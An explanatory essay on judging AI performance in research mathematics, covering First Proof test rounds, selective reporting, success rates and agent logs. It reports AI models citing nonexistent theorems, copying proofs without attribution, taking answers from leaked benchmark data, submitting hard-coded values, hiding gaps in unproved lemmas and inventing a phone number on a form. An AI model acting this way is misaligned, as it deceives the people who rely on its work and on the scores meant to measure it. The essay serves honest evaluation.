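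The title of Nature's news article on the round, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), makes the comparison sound fairer than it was. Humans were bound to score ten out of ten, because the organisers accepted only problems that people had already solved. Some contributors had worked for months on a problem in their own speciality, whereas each AI system had a day to attempt ten problems in ten different fields.

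### What the contributors wrote beforehand

Before the test, each problem's contributors registered a statement describing what was new about their proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. These statements help readers interpret a pass because the AI's performance could not have influenced what the contributors wrote.

**Problem 2** came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. A Möbius band is a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. Schwartz had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for a proof of the same limit for a different kind of band, made of triangles that shrink along the band's edge and stretch along their other two sides.

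Schwartz wrote that to solve the problem, an AI would need either to find its own proof or to recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and adapt it to the new setting. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve the problem fairly quickly, but thought someone without it might take years, as he had on the original. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

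Three systems passed, and all three followed his paper. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness reused his labels without citing him, and ChatGPT cited the paper only as background for a different part of the proof. One referee, apparently the paper's author, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the papers cited. These passes show that AI can adapt a difficult published proof to a new setting, in ChatGPT's case for $12. By the standard Schwartz set in advance, they don't show that AI could have found the central idea. ProofCouncil did surprise the referees with a construction in the second half of its answer.

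**Problem 5** is much better evidence of originality. It concerns a randomly moving curve with fixed ends that gets an infinitely sharp push wherever its height is zero. The task is to decide whether the curve can have more than one stable long-run pattern of behaviour. Jonathan Mattingly of Duke University wrote that he and two colleagues had needed four to five weeks to show that it can't. The sharp push had kept them from using several classical methods.

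ProofCouncil found an estimate that controlled the push, which let it finish with a classical argument based on Girsanov's theorem, one of the tools Mattingly had described as hard to apply here. It also proved an intermediate result stronger than the humans' version. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless, and it cost $313. ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof, but it treated a theorem that holds *almost* everywhere as though it held everywhere. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot the mistake.

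No system solved Problem 4. Larry Guth of MIT posed the problem, which concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never enlarge any two-dimensional area. The task was to prove that, under certain conditions, the first box must be large enough in at least one of two specified ways. Guth had proved this as a young researcher in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. The main new idea in his proof was a way to distinguish the problem from a similar but easier one that mathematicians had already solved.

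- ProofCouncil spent $951, more than on any other problem. It made real progress and stated clearly that it had not finished, but it missed Guth's most original idea.
- The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
- ChatGPT quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that would have settled the problem at once. The paper contains no such theorem.
- Momus began with two false inequalities. Doubling every length multiplies one side of each by 16 and the other by 32, so they can't hold for boxes of every size.

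The time that people needed was a poor guide to what AI could solve. Eight of the ten statements give some indication of it.

| Problem | Human effort, according to the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2, Möbius bands | Fairly quick with Schwartz's paper, perhaps years without it | 3 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | Four to five months of serious effort by two people | 2 of 3 |
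| 5, random equations | Four to five weeks for a group of three | 1 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 8, matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from existing literature, in subject matter or in the ideas needed. Problems 2 and 4 fit this pattern well, but problem 6 fits it less well, because ChatGPT solved it for $11 even though its contributors considered their argument rather novel and said there was little literature on the subject.

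In the statement for problem 8, the contributors also forecast that a sufficiently advanced AI had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. The best attempt, from the UCLA harness, needed major revisions. One problem is too little evidence that they were badly calibrated, but they were right that verification was the difficult step. ChatGPT explained the easy parts clearly but covered the crucial verification in one vague paragraph.

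### Round three: wrong answers cost marks

The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours each and no human input. About 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the organisers' report and gives the numbers of correct answers for Siege and MerLean.

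| System | Main model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem had a correct answer from at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra cost $36, or about $210 and $5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil's two additional correct answers therefore cost over $900 each. The organisers worry that access to computing could become a barrier in basic mathematical research. But both systems cost less than their June versions, and GPT-6 Astra's cost fell by more than two thirds.

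First Proof states that both systems solved two more problems than in June. That is correct for OpenAI's model, which rose from five to seven. But according to the published verdicts, ProofCouncil rose by three, from six to nine. The organisers may be counting the June problem that ProofCouncil missed because of the server errors, which would make its June score seven.

Negative marking was new in this round. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing for a problem got zero. The organisers wanted to discourage wrong proofs, which waste experts' time.

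Siege, which Anthropic supplied, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. It gets no credit for withholding answers when systems are ranked by correct answers. On a simplified scale of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a withheld one and −1 for a wrong one, Siege would have scored 1, while a system with four right and six wrong would have scored −2 despite solving more problems. Submitting an answer is worthwhile on this scale only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. For a mathematician who has to check every proof, Siege's caution could be more useful than one additional solution.

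The separate attribution scores fixed a weakness in the June grading, which had let plagiarised proofs pass with no sign of the problem in the final rating. In June, referees had flagged citation problems in nine of ChatGPT's ten answers. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was still poor, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

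Humanize was the first entrant built on an **open-weight model**, which anyone can download and run. It used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and cost about $2,000. All of its answers contained major errors, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models lag much further in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks.

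The reviewers' comparison is stronger evidence for that conclusion than the score of zero, because a system with a 25% chance of solving each problem would still solve none of ten about 6% of the time. Humanize was the only harness that used Kimi K3, and the model might have solved something with a better one. The organisers plan to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027, to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

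### Do the rounds show that AI improved?

Ten problems are too few to measure a system's success rate precisely. If the problems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a score of seven out of ten would run from about 35% to 93%. A system with a constant 60% chance of solving each problem would have about a one-in-four chance of solving at least two more problems in a second ten-problem round than in the first.

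The organisers can't easily use many more problems, because a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year and experts have to grade the proofs by hand. After the second round, Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Jenne and colleagues mention a larger alternative, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. Each question has a single well-defined answer, which makes grading much easier, but a system can sometimes reach the right answer without a valid proof.

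The limit on the human proofs also rose from about five pages to eight and then twelve, which suggests that the later problems were harder. If so, the rise in scores understates how much AI improved. But a page limit is a crude measure of difficulty, and no problem appeared in more than one round. The organisers could measure the change in difficulty by also running an older model on each new set. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the October problems would probably have cost little more than the $117 it cost in June.

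Old problems can't fill this gap very well once their answers are public. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom had built UCLA's June entry, later ran a new harness called Ansatz on the October problems. It solved eight within a time cap and a ninth after the researchers lifted the cap. They turned off web access and kept the published answers out of the runs, but a language model checked whether Ansatz had reached the right conclusions, and no human referee reviewed the proofs. They acknowledge that such results differ from expert validation, and their total is therefore not comparable to ProofCouncil's.

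### Did screening make the problems too hard?

The organisers try candidate problems on existing models before choosing the final ten. This is a sensible way to find problems that models misunderstand or can answer from the literature, but it may also exclude the lemmas that are easiest for AI. A score of seven out of ten is therefore not an estimate of the share of research lemmas that AI can prove.

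For round two, contributors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the final ten problems. The organisers discarded only two problems at this stage, so the screening probably had a modest effect on the overall result. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of questions at around 20. If the two discarded problems had stayed in and AI had solved both, the result would have been nine out of twelve, or 75% instead of 70%.

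Screening may have put Momus at a disadvantage against the other three systems. Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems during screening. The others relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not used for screening because OpenAI did not offer it with a guarantee that no data would be kept.

That guarantee mattered because a company could otherwise have seen the problems early. During the first round's screening, the organisers turned off the option to share their chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. For the second round, the organisers used a service that let them query the models without the companies retaining anything.

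### Who paid for the tests?

The first round had no outside funding. For the second, the organisers solicited donations from companies whose systems they were considering. They received money from Anthropic and OpenAI and grants from foundations, and money from Google.org was pending. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the third round, in which each had a system. Google.org and the American defence research agency DARPA supported it too.

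This is a conflict of interest, since the organisers may want the companies to keep donating. They respond that the donations come without conditions, pay for creating problems and assessing answers, and don't pay the editorial board or the directors. Problem contributors agreed not to work for AI companies for several months, and referees graded anonymous answers. The foundation also publishes its expenses.

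These safeguards protect the grading well, because anyone who suspects favouritism can read the proofs and the referees' reports, but they give less protection to earlier decisions, such as which systems to accept and how to word the rules. The results show little sign of favouritism. An academic team finished first in both formal rounds, and Anthropic's entry solved only three problems in October. Taking money only from foundations would remove the concern, but the organisers would then have to raise enough to pay for the expert reviews.

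### Why leave out the strongest models?

The rule about public models kept some of the most capable systems out of the second round. Castelvecchi names Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had not released. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal tests of AI, told Castelvecchi he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

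The organisers want to inform mathematicians about tools they could use themselves, given enough money. Public models also let others repeat the runs with the published code. In March, Abouzaid told Scientific American that the organisers would need to run any non-public model themselves, which suggests that they had not yet ruled such models out.

The rule suits mathematicians deciding what to use now, but it makes the scores a poor guide to the limits of AI. On 6 October, the day after testing ended in round three, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. One public system solving First Proof's problems is enough to refute a claim that no AI system can solve problems like these, but the results can't support a claim that AI is unable to solve a problem when the companies' strongest systems never attempted it.

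## What goes wrong when only successes are reported?

An AI system that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to failures, so a system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries. A promoter testing the first system and a sceptic testing the second will both probably find the example they want.

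A genuine example can mislead people. **Selective reporting** means publishing only the attempts that support a claim, whether they are successes or failures. To interpret a published success, readers need the **denominator**, the number of attempts or problems it came from. How much the denominator matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has done this task at least once | One success that other people have checked | A serious error in that success |
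| AI can do this task at a given price | Successes, with the cost of every attempt | A higher price once the failures count |
| AI does this task reliably | A high success rate on tasks that nobody picked after seeing the results | A low success rate on such tasks |
| No current AI can do this task | Many failures by the strongest systems, with good harnesses and large budgets | One checked success |

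A short run of failures is weak evidence that a system can't do something. A system with a 63% chance of success on each attempt still has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. Showing that a system is reliable takes more trials. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance of getting 59 answers in a row right, so a tester needs about 59 straight successes to be fairly confident that a system is right more than 95% of the time.

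A system with a low success rate can still be useful if a computer can check its answers. Lean checks formal proofs, for example, so a mathematician can run a system with a 5% success rate until it produces a valid proof, which will take 20 tries on average. But if an expert has to read every answer, the 19 bad ones may take more effort than the good one is worth.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. Nobody could check this without the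 company's records.

OpenAI disclosed more in its next release, on 6 October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company published 722 papers by an internal model, sorted into 372 groups, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). They report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. The success rate depends on which of these results are counted as successes.

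| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

These rates are approximate, partly because a group may cover more than one problem. For example, the catalogue in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, has one entry for both the Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger conjectures. If OpenAI counted them separately among the 4,000, the model solved more problems than there are groups.

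A Lean proof doesn't quite guarantee a solution either. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the release matched the original problems. The most famous result rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues thought there was little room for a mismatch in this result because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

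The results without Lean proofs are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because a sign error broke the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, and note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. If each repair affected one paper, these 17 papers are 2.4% of the release. The final figure will probably be higher, because mathematicians will need months to work through the papers, according to a Scientific American prediction quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

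Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI also said most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the model worked largely on its own. But a single prompt can contain a mathematician's best idea about where to look. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other 362 prompts contained.

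The cost is also hard to interpret. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If each unsuccessful problem also took three hours, the company used about 32 hours for every result, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The failures may have taken longer, because a system can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise search until it reaches a limit.

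### Did the success rate fall from 45% to 9%?

Leech and colleagues call 372 results from 4,000 problems "insanely impressive", but note that this rate is lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They don't say what the 45% was a share of, so the comparison is not evidence that the model got worse or that OpenAI had exaggerated earlier.

The choice of problems could explain the whole difference. Suppose a company gives its model 100 promising problems and the model solves 45. The company then gives the same model 3,900 harder problems, and it solves 327, or about 8%. The overall rate is now 372 out of 4,000, although the model hasn't changed.

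The number of tries could also explain the difference between the two counts. A system with a 9.3% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 44% chance of solving it at least once in six tries. The company may also have allowed more computing or accepted partial solutions in one of the counts. Its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, while most of the October results used one agent.

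Even within the October release, the success rate varies with the choice of problems. The results include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models ranked as most important. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model had some success on 18% of them, about twice its rate on the full list. This may mean that importance is a poor guide to difficulty, or that OpenAI worked harder on the famous problems.

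Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not shared how it chose problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of 4,000 partly addresses the second complaint, since it implies a failure rate of about 91%. But without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, a mathematician can't use that figure to predict how the model would do on a new problem.

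### Nine of 353 and 44 of 492

In May, Google DeepMind had reported how many problems its agent attempted as well as how many it solved. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, an agent in which language models write proofs in Lean and use its error messages to improve them. They ran it on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems that were available in Lean in a public library at the time. These problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%.

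The agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44 of them, or 8.9%. Its success rate on one collection was more than three times its rate on the other, so a success rate depends on the problems as well as the system.

Selection had already raised the success rate on the OEIS conjectures. According to *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), the DeepMind team began with 2,649 conjectures, asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof, and then dropped eight for technical reasons. The 8.9% success rate applies to conjectures chosen this way, not to the encyclopedia's open conjectures as a whole. Adamczewski also found only 38 OEIS proofs in the project's public repository, six fewer than the DeepMind paper reports.

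*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that some of the 353 statements are parts or variants of the same problem. The nine solved statements come from seven Erdős problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. For another, the answer depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended. The other two remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant. "Nine statements", "seven problems" and "four problems" all accurately describe what the agent solved, but only the nine should be reported out of 353, since both numbers count statements.

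Another study of Erdős problems has a less reliable ratio. Researchers used AI to screen 700 conjectures that a website listed as open, and experts who evaluated the output counted 13 results (1.9%) as successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers the AI found in existing literature and because nobody had separately checked that all 700 problems were open.

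Tsoukalas and colleagues tested simpler versions of their agent only on the nine Erdős statements that the full version had solved. The most basic version could solve all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. This is good evidence that the full agent's additional components were often unnecessary. However, the comparison could not show whether the basic agent would also have solved some of the 344 statements on which the full agent failed. Testing both versions on a random sample of those failures would have been fairer to the basic agent.

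### What the failures teach

Without the failures, readers can't work out the **expected cost** of a success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen in advance as especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Someone who saw only the two successes would think a solution costs about $230. Including Astra's 66 failures at $300 each raises the cost to about $10,000 per solution.

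The researchers also left a correct disproof out of the score because it went over budget. Their software had used the wrong price for GPT-6 Astra, so the model could spend more than $500 on each attempt, and it spent $405 disproving a third conjecture. They could easily have defended a score of three, but that score would have relied on a larger budget than the study had set.

The third result was reported separately, along with further attempts that used larger budgets and different settings. Together, these attempts show why an average success rate can mislead.

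| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Erdős problem 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Erdős problem 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Erdős problem 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Erdős problem 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Erdős problem 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%, but hardly any of the conjectures had a 7% chance of being solved on a given try. The model solved two of them on every try, three on some tries, and the other 56 on none of their two to five tries. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that every try has the same chance of success, so it would greatly overestimate the value of repeating the 56 hard cases. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved.

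Failures can also reveal recurring errors. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the most promising unfinished proofs from a random sample of the problems their agent failed to solve. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the original problem. It did this even when told not to. In several other cases, it left a lemma unproved, claiming that the lemma was an established result, but the researchers found that no such result existed. A mathematician who knows about these errors can start by reading the shortest unproved lemma and looking up every theorem the proof cites.

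OpenAI's sign error also suggests that referees with limited time should begin with the papers that support the most others, because an error in one of those can break all the papers that depend on it. Leech and colleagues give the example of a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The paper's proof relies on two other new results from the same October release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 86%.

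A failure is poor evidence of a limit on AI's mathematical ability if something else stopped the system. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard theorem the argument needs. Technical faults can also stop a system, as in tests of the proof-finding agent described in *h1* (2026), where all 16 runs on Erdős problem 125 ended when the Lean software timed out. The paper counts these errors as failures, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom left out additional attempts cut short by infrastructure faults.

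It is reasonable either to count timeouts as failures or to exclude them. A user who pays for a run gets nothing from a timeout, but a researcher studying mathematical ability would prefer to exclude it. Reporting timeouts as a separate category would let readers calculate either rate. *h1* also reports cost only for successful runs, so it gives no cost for problem 125, where all 16 runs failed but still cost money.

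### From overall scores to item-by-item results

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made a general case for publishing failures well before these studies, in their 2023 *Science* article *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. They argued that overall scores and a lack of access to the underlying results make AI systems hard to understand. One of their recommendations was to release a model's results on every test item so that outside researchers could analyse them, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*.

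In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell gives the example of a report that a chatbot had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, without details of which questions it got wrong. Suppose that two chatbots each answer 90 of 100 legal questions correctly. One makes ten scattered mistakes, while the other gets every question about filing deadlines wrong. A law firm could use the second chatbot fairly safely if a person always checked the deadlines, but the overall score doesn't show this.

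Melanie Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, acknowledged that new publication rules for academics would not be enough, because so much AI development happens at companies. The record since then supports her. Researchers who test public models now sometimes publish very detailed results. Adamczewski and Bloom, for example, reported the outcome and cost of each solution. OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems in the first First Proof round, including the wrong ones, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), but its August release did not give the total number of attempts. In his complaint about unannounced failures that same month, Tao added that much of the public evidence was also subject to "non-scientific incentives".

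Publishing every item may let future models train on the questions and answers. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest a partial solution for open problems. Once somebody solves a problem, testers can leave it out when assessing models trained after that date, and compare all models on the remaining problems. For tests with known answers, a company could publish the score for each item with a short description of its topic, and show the full questions only to outside researchers who agree to keep them private.

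### Collections of chatbot errors

People who doubt AI's abilities often collect its mistakes, such as wrong sums, invented court cases and answers that contradict themselves. A public collection is useful because each entry is a specific claim that others can test. One well-documented fabricated source is enough to refute a company's claim that its chatbot never makes up sources. A large collection can also show that mistakes that seem unrelated share a cause, which gives developers something to fix and users something to watch for.

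But a collection of errors has the same weakness as a company's list of successes. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and makes an absurd mistake once in a million answers, its users will see 1,000 such mistakes every day. A list of 1,000 mistakes can't show whether the chatbot is wrong once in ten answers or once in a million. The person who submitted a mistake may also have asked the question 20 times before getting a bad answer.

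Collectors also tend to find errors that are easy to spot. Anyone can see that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word, but it may take a specialist to notice a subtle gap in a proof. Less obvious errors are often more dangerous, and an amusing public list probably contains few of them.

Reported failures can go out of date within months. As of May 2026, AlphaProof Nexus had failed on 448 of the 492 OEIS conjectures it tried. By August, Adamczewski had tested ordinary language models on the same set, using a simple harness and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), including at least 103 on which AlphaProof Nexus had failed. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. A sceptic who in September cited the May failures as evidence of what AI could not do would have been wrong about many of them.

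Some failures on harder problems were just as short-lived. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, published in September, none of the five models tested could settle whether the plane needs exactly five colours if points one unit apart must always have different colours. Fortnow's catalogue of OpenAI's October release includes a paper showing that five colours are not enough. The internal model behind that paper was not one of the five, so the September result was accurate for the systems tested but a poor guide to what AI could do a month later.

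A correct answer to an old entry doesn't always mean that the weakness has gone, because developers can train on well-known examples, as Gary Marcus argued about Scott Alexander's image prompts. Testers can check by changing the names and numbers in the question. They also need to know the original prompt, the model's version and settings, the date and the number of tries. If the maintainers of a collection reran every entry on each major new model and kept those that models now answer correctly, readers could tell which errors persisted and which lasted only a few months.

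## What do shared logs show that a score does not?

Reported successes and failures are equally hard to interpret if nobody knows the prompt, the model's version or the number of tries. A shared log supplies these details. It also records how the system reached its answer, which a score leaves out.

### What a log should contain

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into what the AI received, what it did and what it submitted for grading. A useful log covers all three in enough detail for a stranger to follow the run.

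| Part of the log | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date | Whether two runs used the same model |
| Harness code | How much planning and checking the software did for the model |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | Whether someone supplied a hint or a method |
| Outputs, including abandoned drafts | Where the system changed its approach |
| Tool calls and what they returned | Whether it worked something out or looked it up |
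| Retries and earlier runs | How many attempts came before the success |
| Cost and time | Whether other people could afford to repeat the run |
| Every human intervention, with the reason | What a person contributed |
| The grader's instructions and decision | Whether the grader passed a wrong answer or failed a right one |

The date matters because some providers swap the model behind a name without notice, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

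Most published results leave out basic settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* audited about 102,000 results and found at least one such setting missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported the same result, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

In this invented example, three teams each report that their system has proved the same lemma.

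| Log entry | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | The lemma | The lemma | The lemma |
| Tool calls | 14 calculations | A web search, then a download of a 1998 thesis | 9 calculations |
| Later messages from the user | None | None | "Step 3 is false" and "Use induction on the number of vertices" |
| Earlier runs | None | None | Six failures, costing $240 |
| Cost of this run | $38 | $2 | $61 |
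| Result | Solved | Solved | Solved |

A leaderboard would give all three teams the same mark, but their logs show how the results differ. Team A's log is good evidence that its system can prove the lemma without help, although the model may have seen a proof in training. Team B's result is contaminated because its system found a proof in the thesis. Team C's user caught the false step and chose the method, and the proof's actual cost was $301.

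### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project, is a large test of what people can learn by reading logs. Its harness runs different AI agents on the same benchmarks and records every model call and its cost. For their 2025 paper, the researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, using nine models on nine benchmarks that covered coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models while it studies how reliably agents perform.

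The researchers released all the logs from the paper, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They searched the logs with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses language models to look for behaviour a researcher has described, and checked a sample of the findings by hand.

Some correct answers came from shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of online research, agents found the benchmark's answers on the web. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across a benchmark's dataset in a web search and took the answer from it. DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results, but it couldn't process the necessary file and submitted a hard-coded value instead.

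The scores also treated very different failures as equal. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details. The logs showed agents booking flights with the wrong card, an error that would matter far more to an airline than a few points of accuracy.

Other scores were too low. In roughly 40% of the tasks that agents failed on three benchmarks, they had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though they might have failed some of these tasks anyway. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better after the team switched harnesses. It then scored 77.8% under automatic grading, but manual grading raised this to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

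The logs also revealed a fault in the researchers' own tests. A ready-made harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included worked examples taken from the benchmark itself. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and it discarded the results.

Patterns in logs can still be misleading. Agents that used tools to verify their answers were 13–87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't show that checking helps, because an agent may get to the checking step only when the task is going well.

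### Models that read logs

Kirgis and colleagues re-examined TAU-bench's airline tasks using logs from 13 models. They had language models judge from the logs whether each answer deserved to pass, without seeing the official verdict, and then checked the tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including required answers that contradicted the airline's policy. With the faulty tasks removed, the average share of tasks that models got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

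That rise is not very surprising, because the researchers began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. The rise implies that the models averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The finding is convincing because another team independently found many of the same problems, which is evidence that the tasks really were faulty.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. On 13 tasks in which a simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

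Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of command-line work. In under an hour, Docent identified timeouts as a probable cause. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and the benchmark's instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one scored seven percentage points higher. But this comparison excludes the tasks that took the newer model longest, which may also be the ones it was worst at. Rerunning both models with more time would be a better test.

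### Long runs in public

The Princeton group has since begun running **open-world evaluations**, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks and researchers study the log closely. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

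According to the log, people stepped in five times. The researchers attribute four of these to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. They acknowledge that calling the crash an infrastructure fault was a judgement, but they published the log, so readers who disagree can count differently.

The log also shows that the agent invented a phone number to fill in Apple's form. Of the total bill of about $1,000, only $25 went on developing and submitting the app, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Someone who saw only the total would greatly overestimate what it costs an agent to make an app.

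*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Agents received the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers and had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' two papers, knowing that AI had written them, and rejected both.

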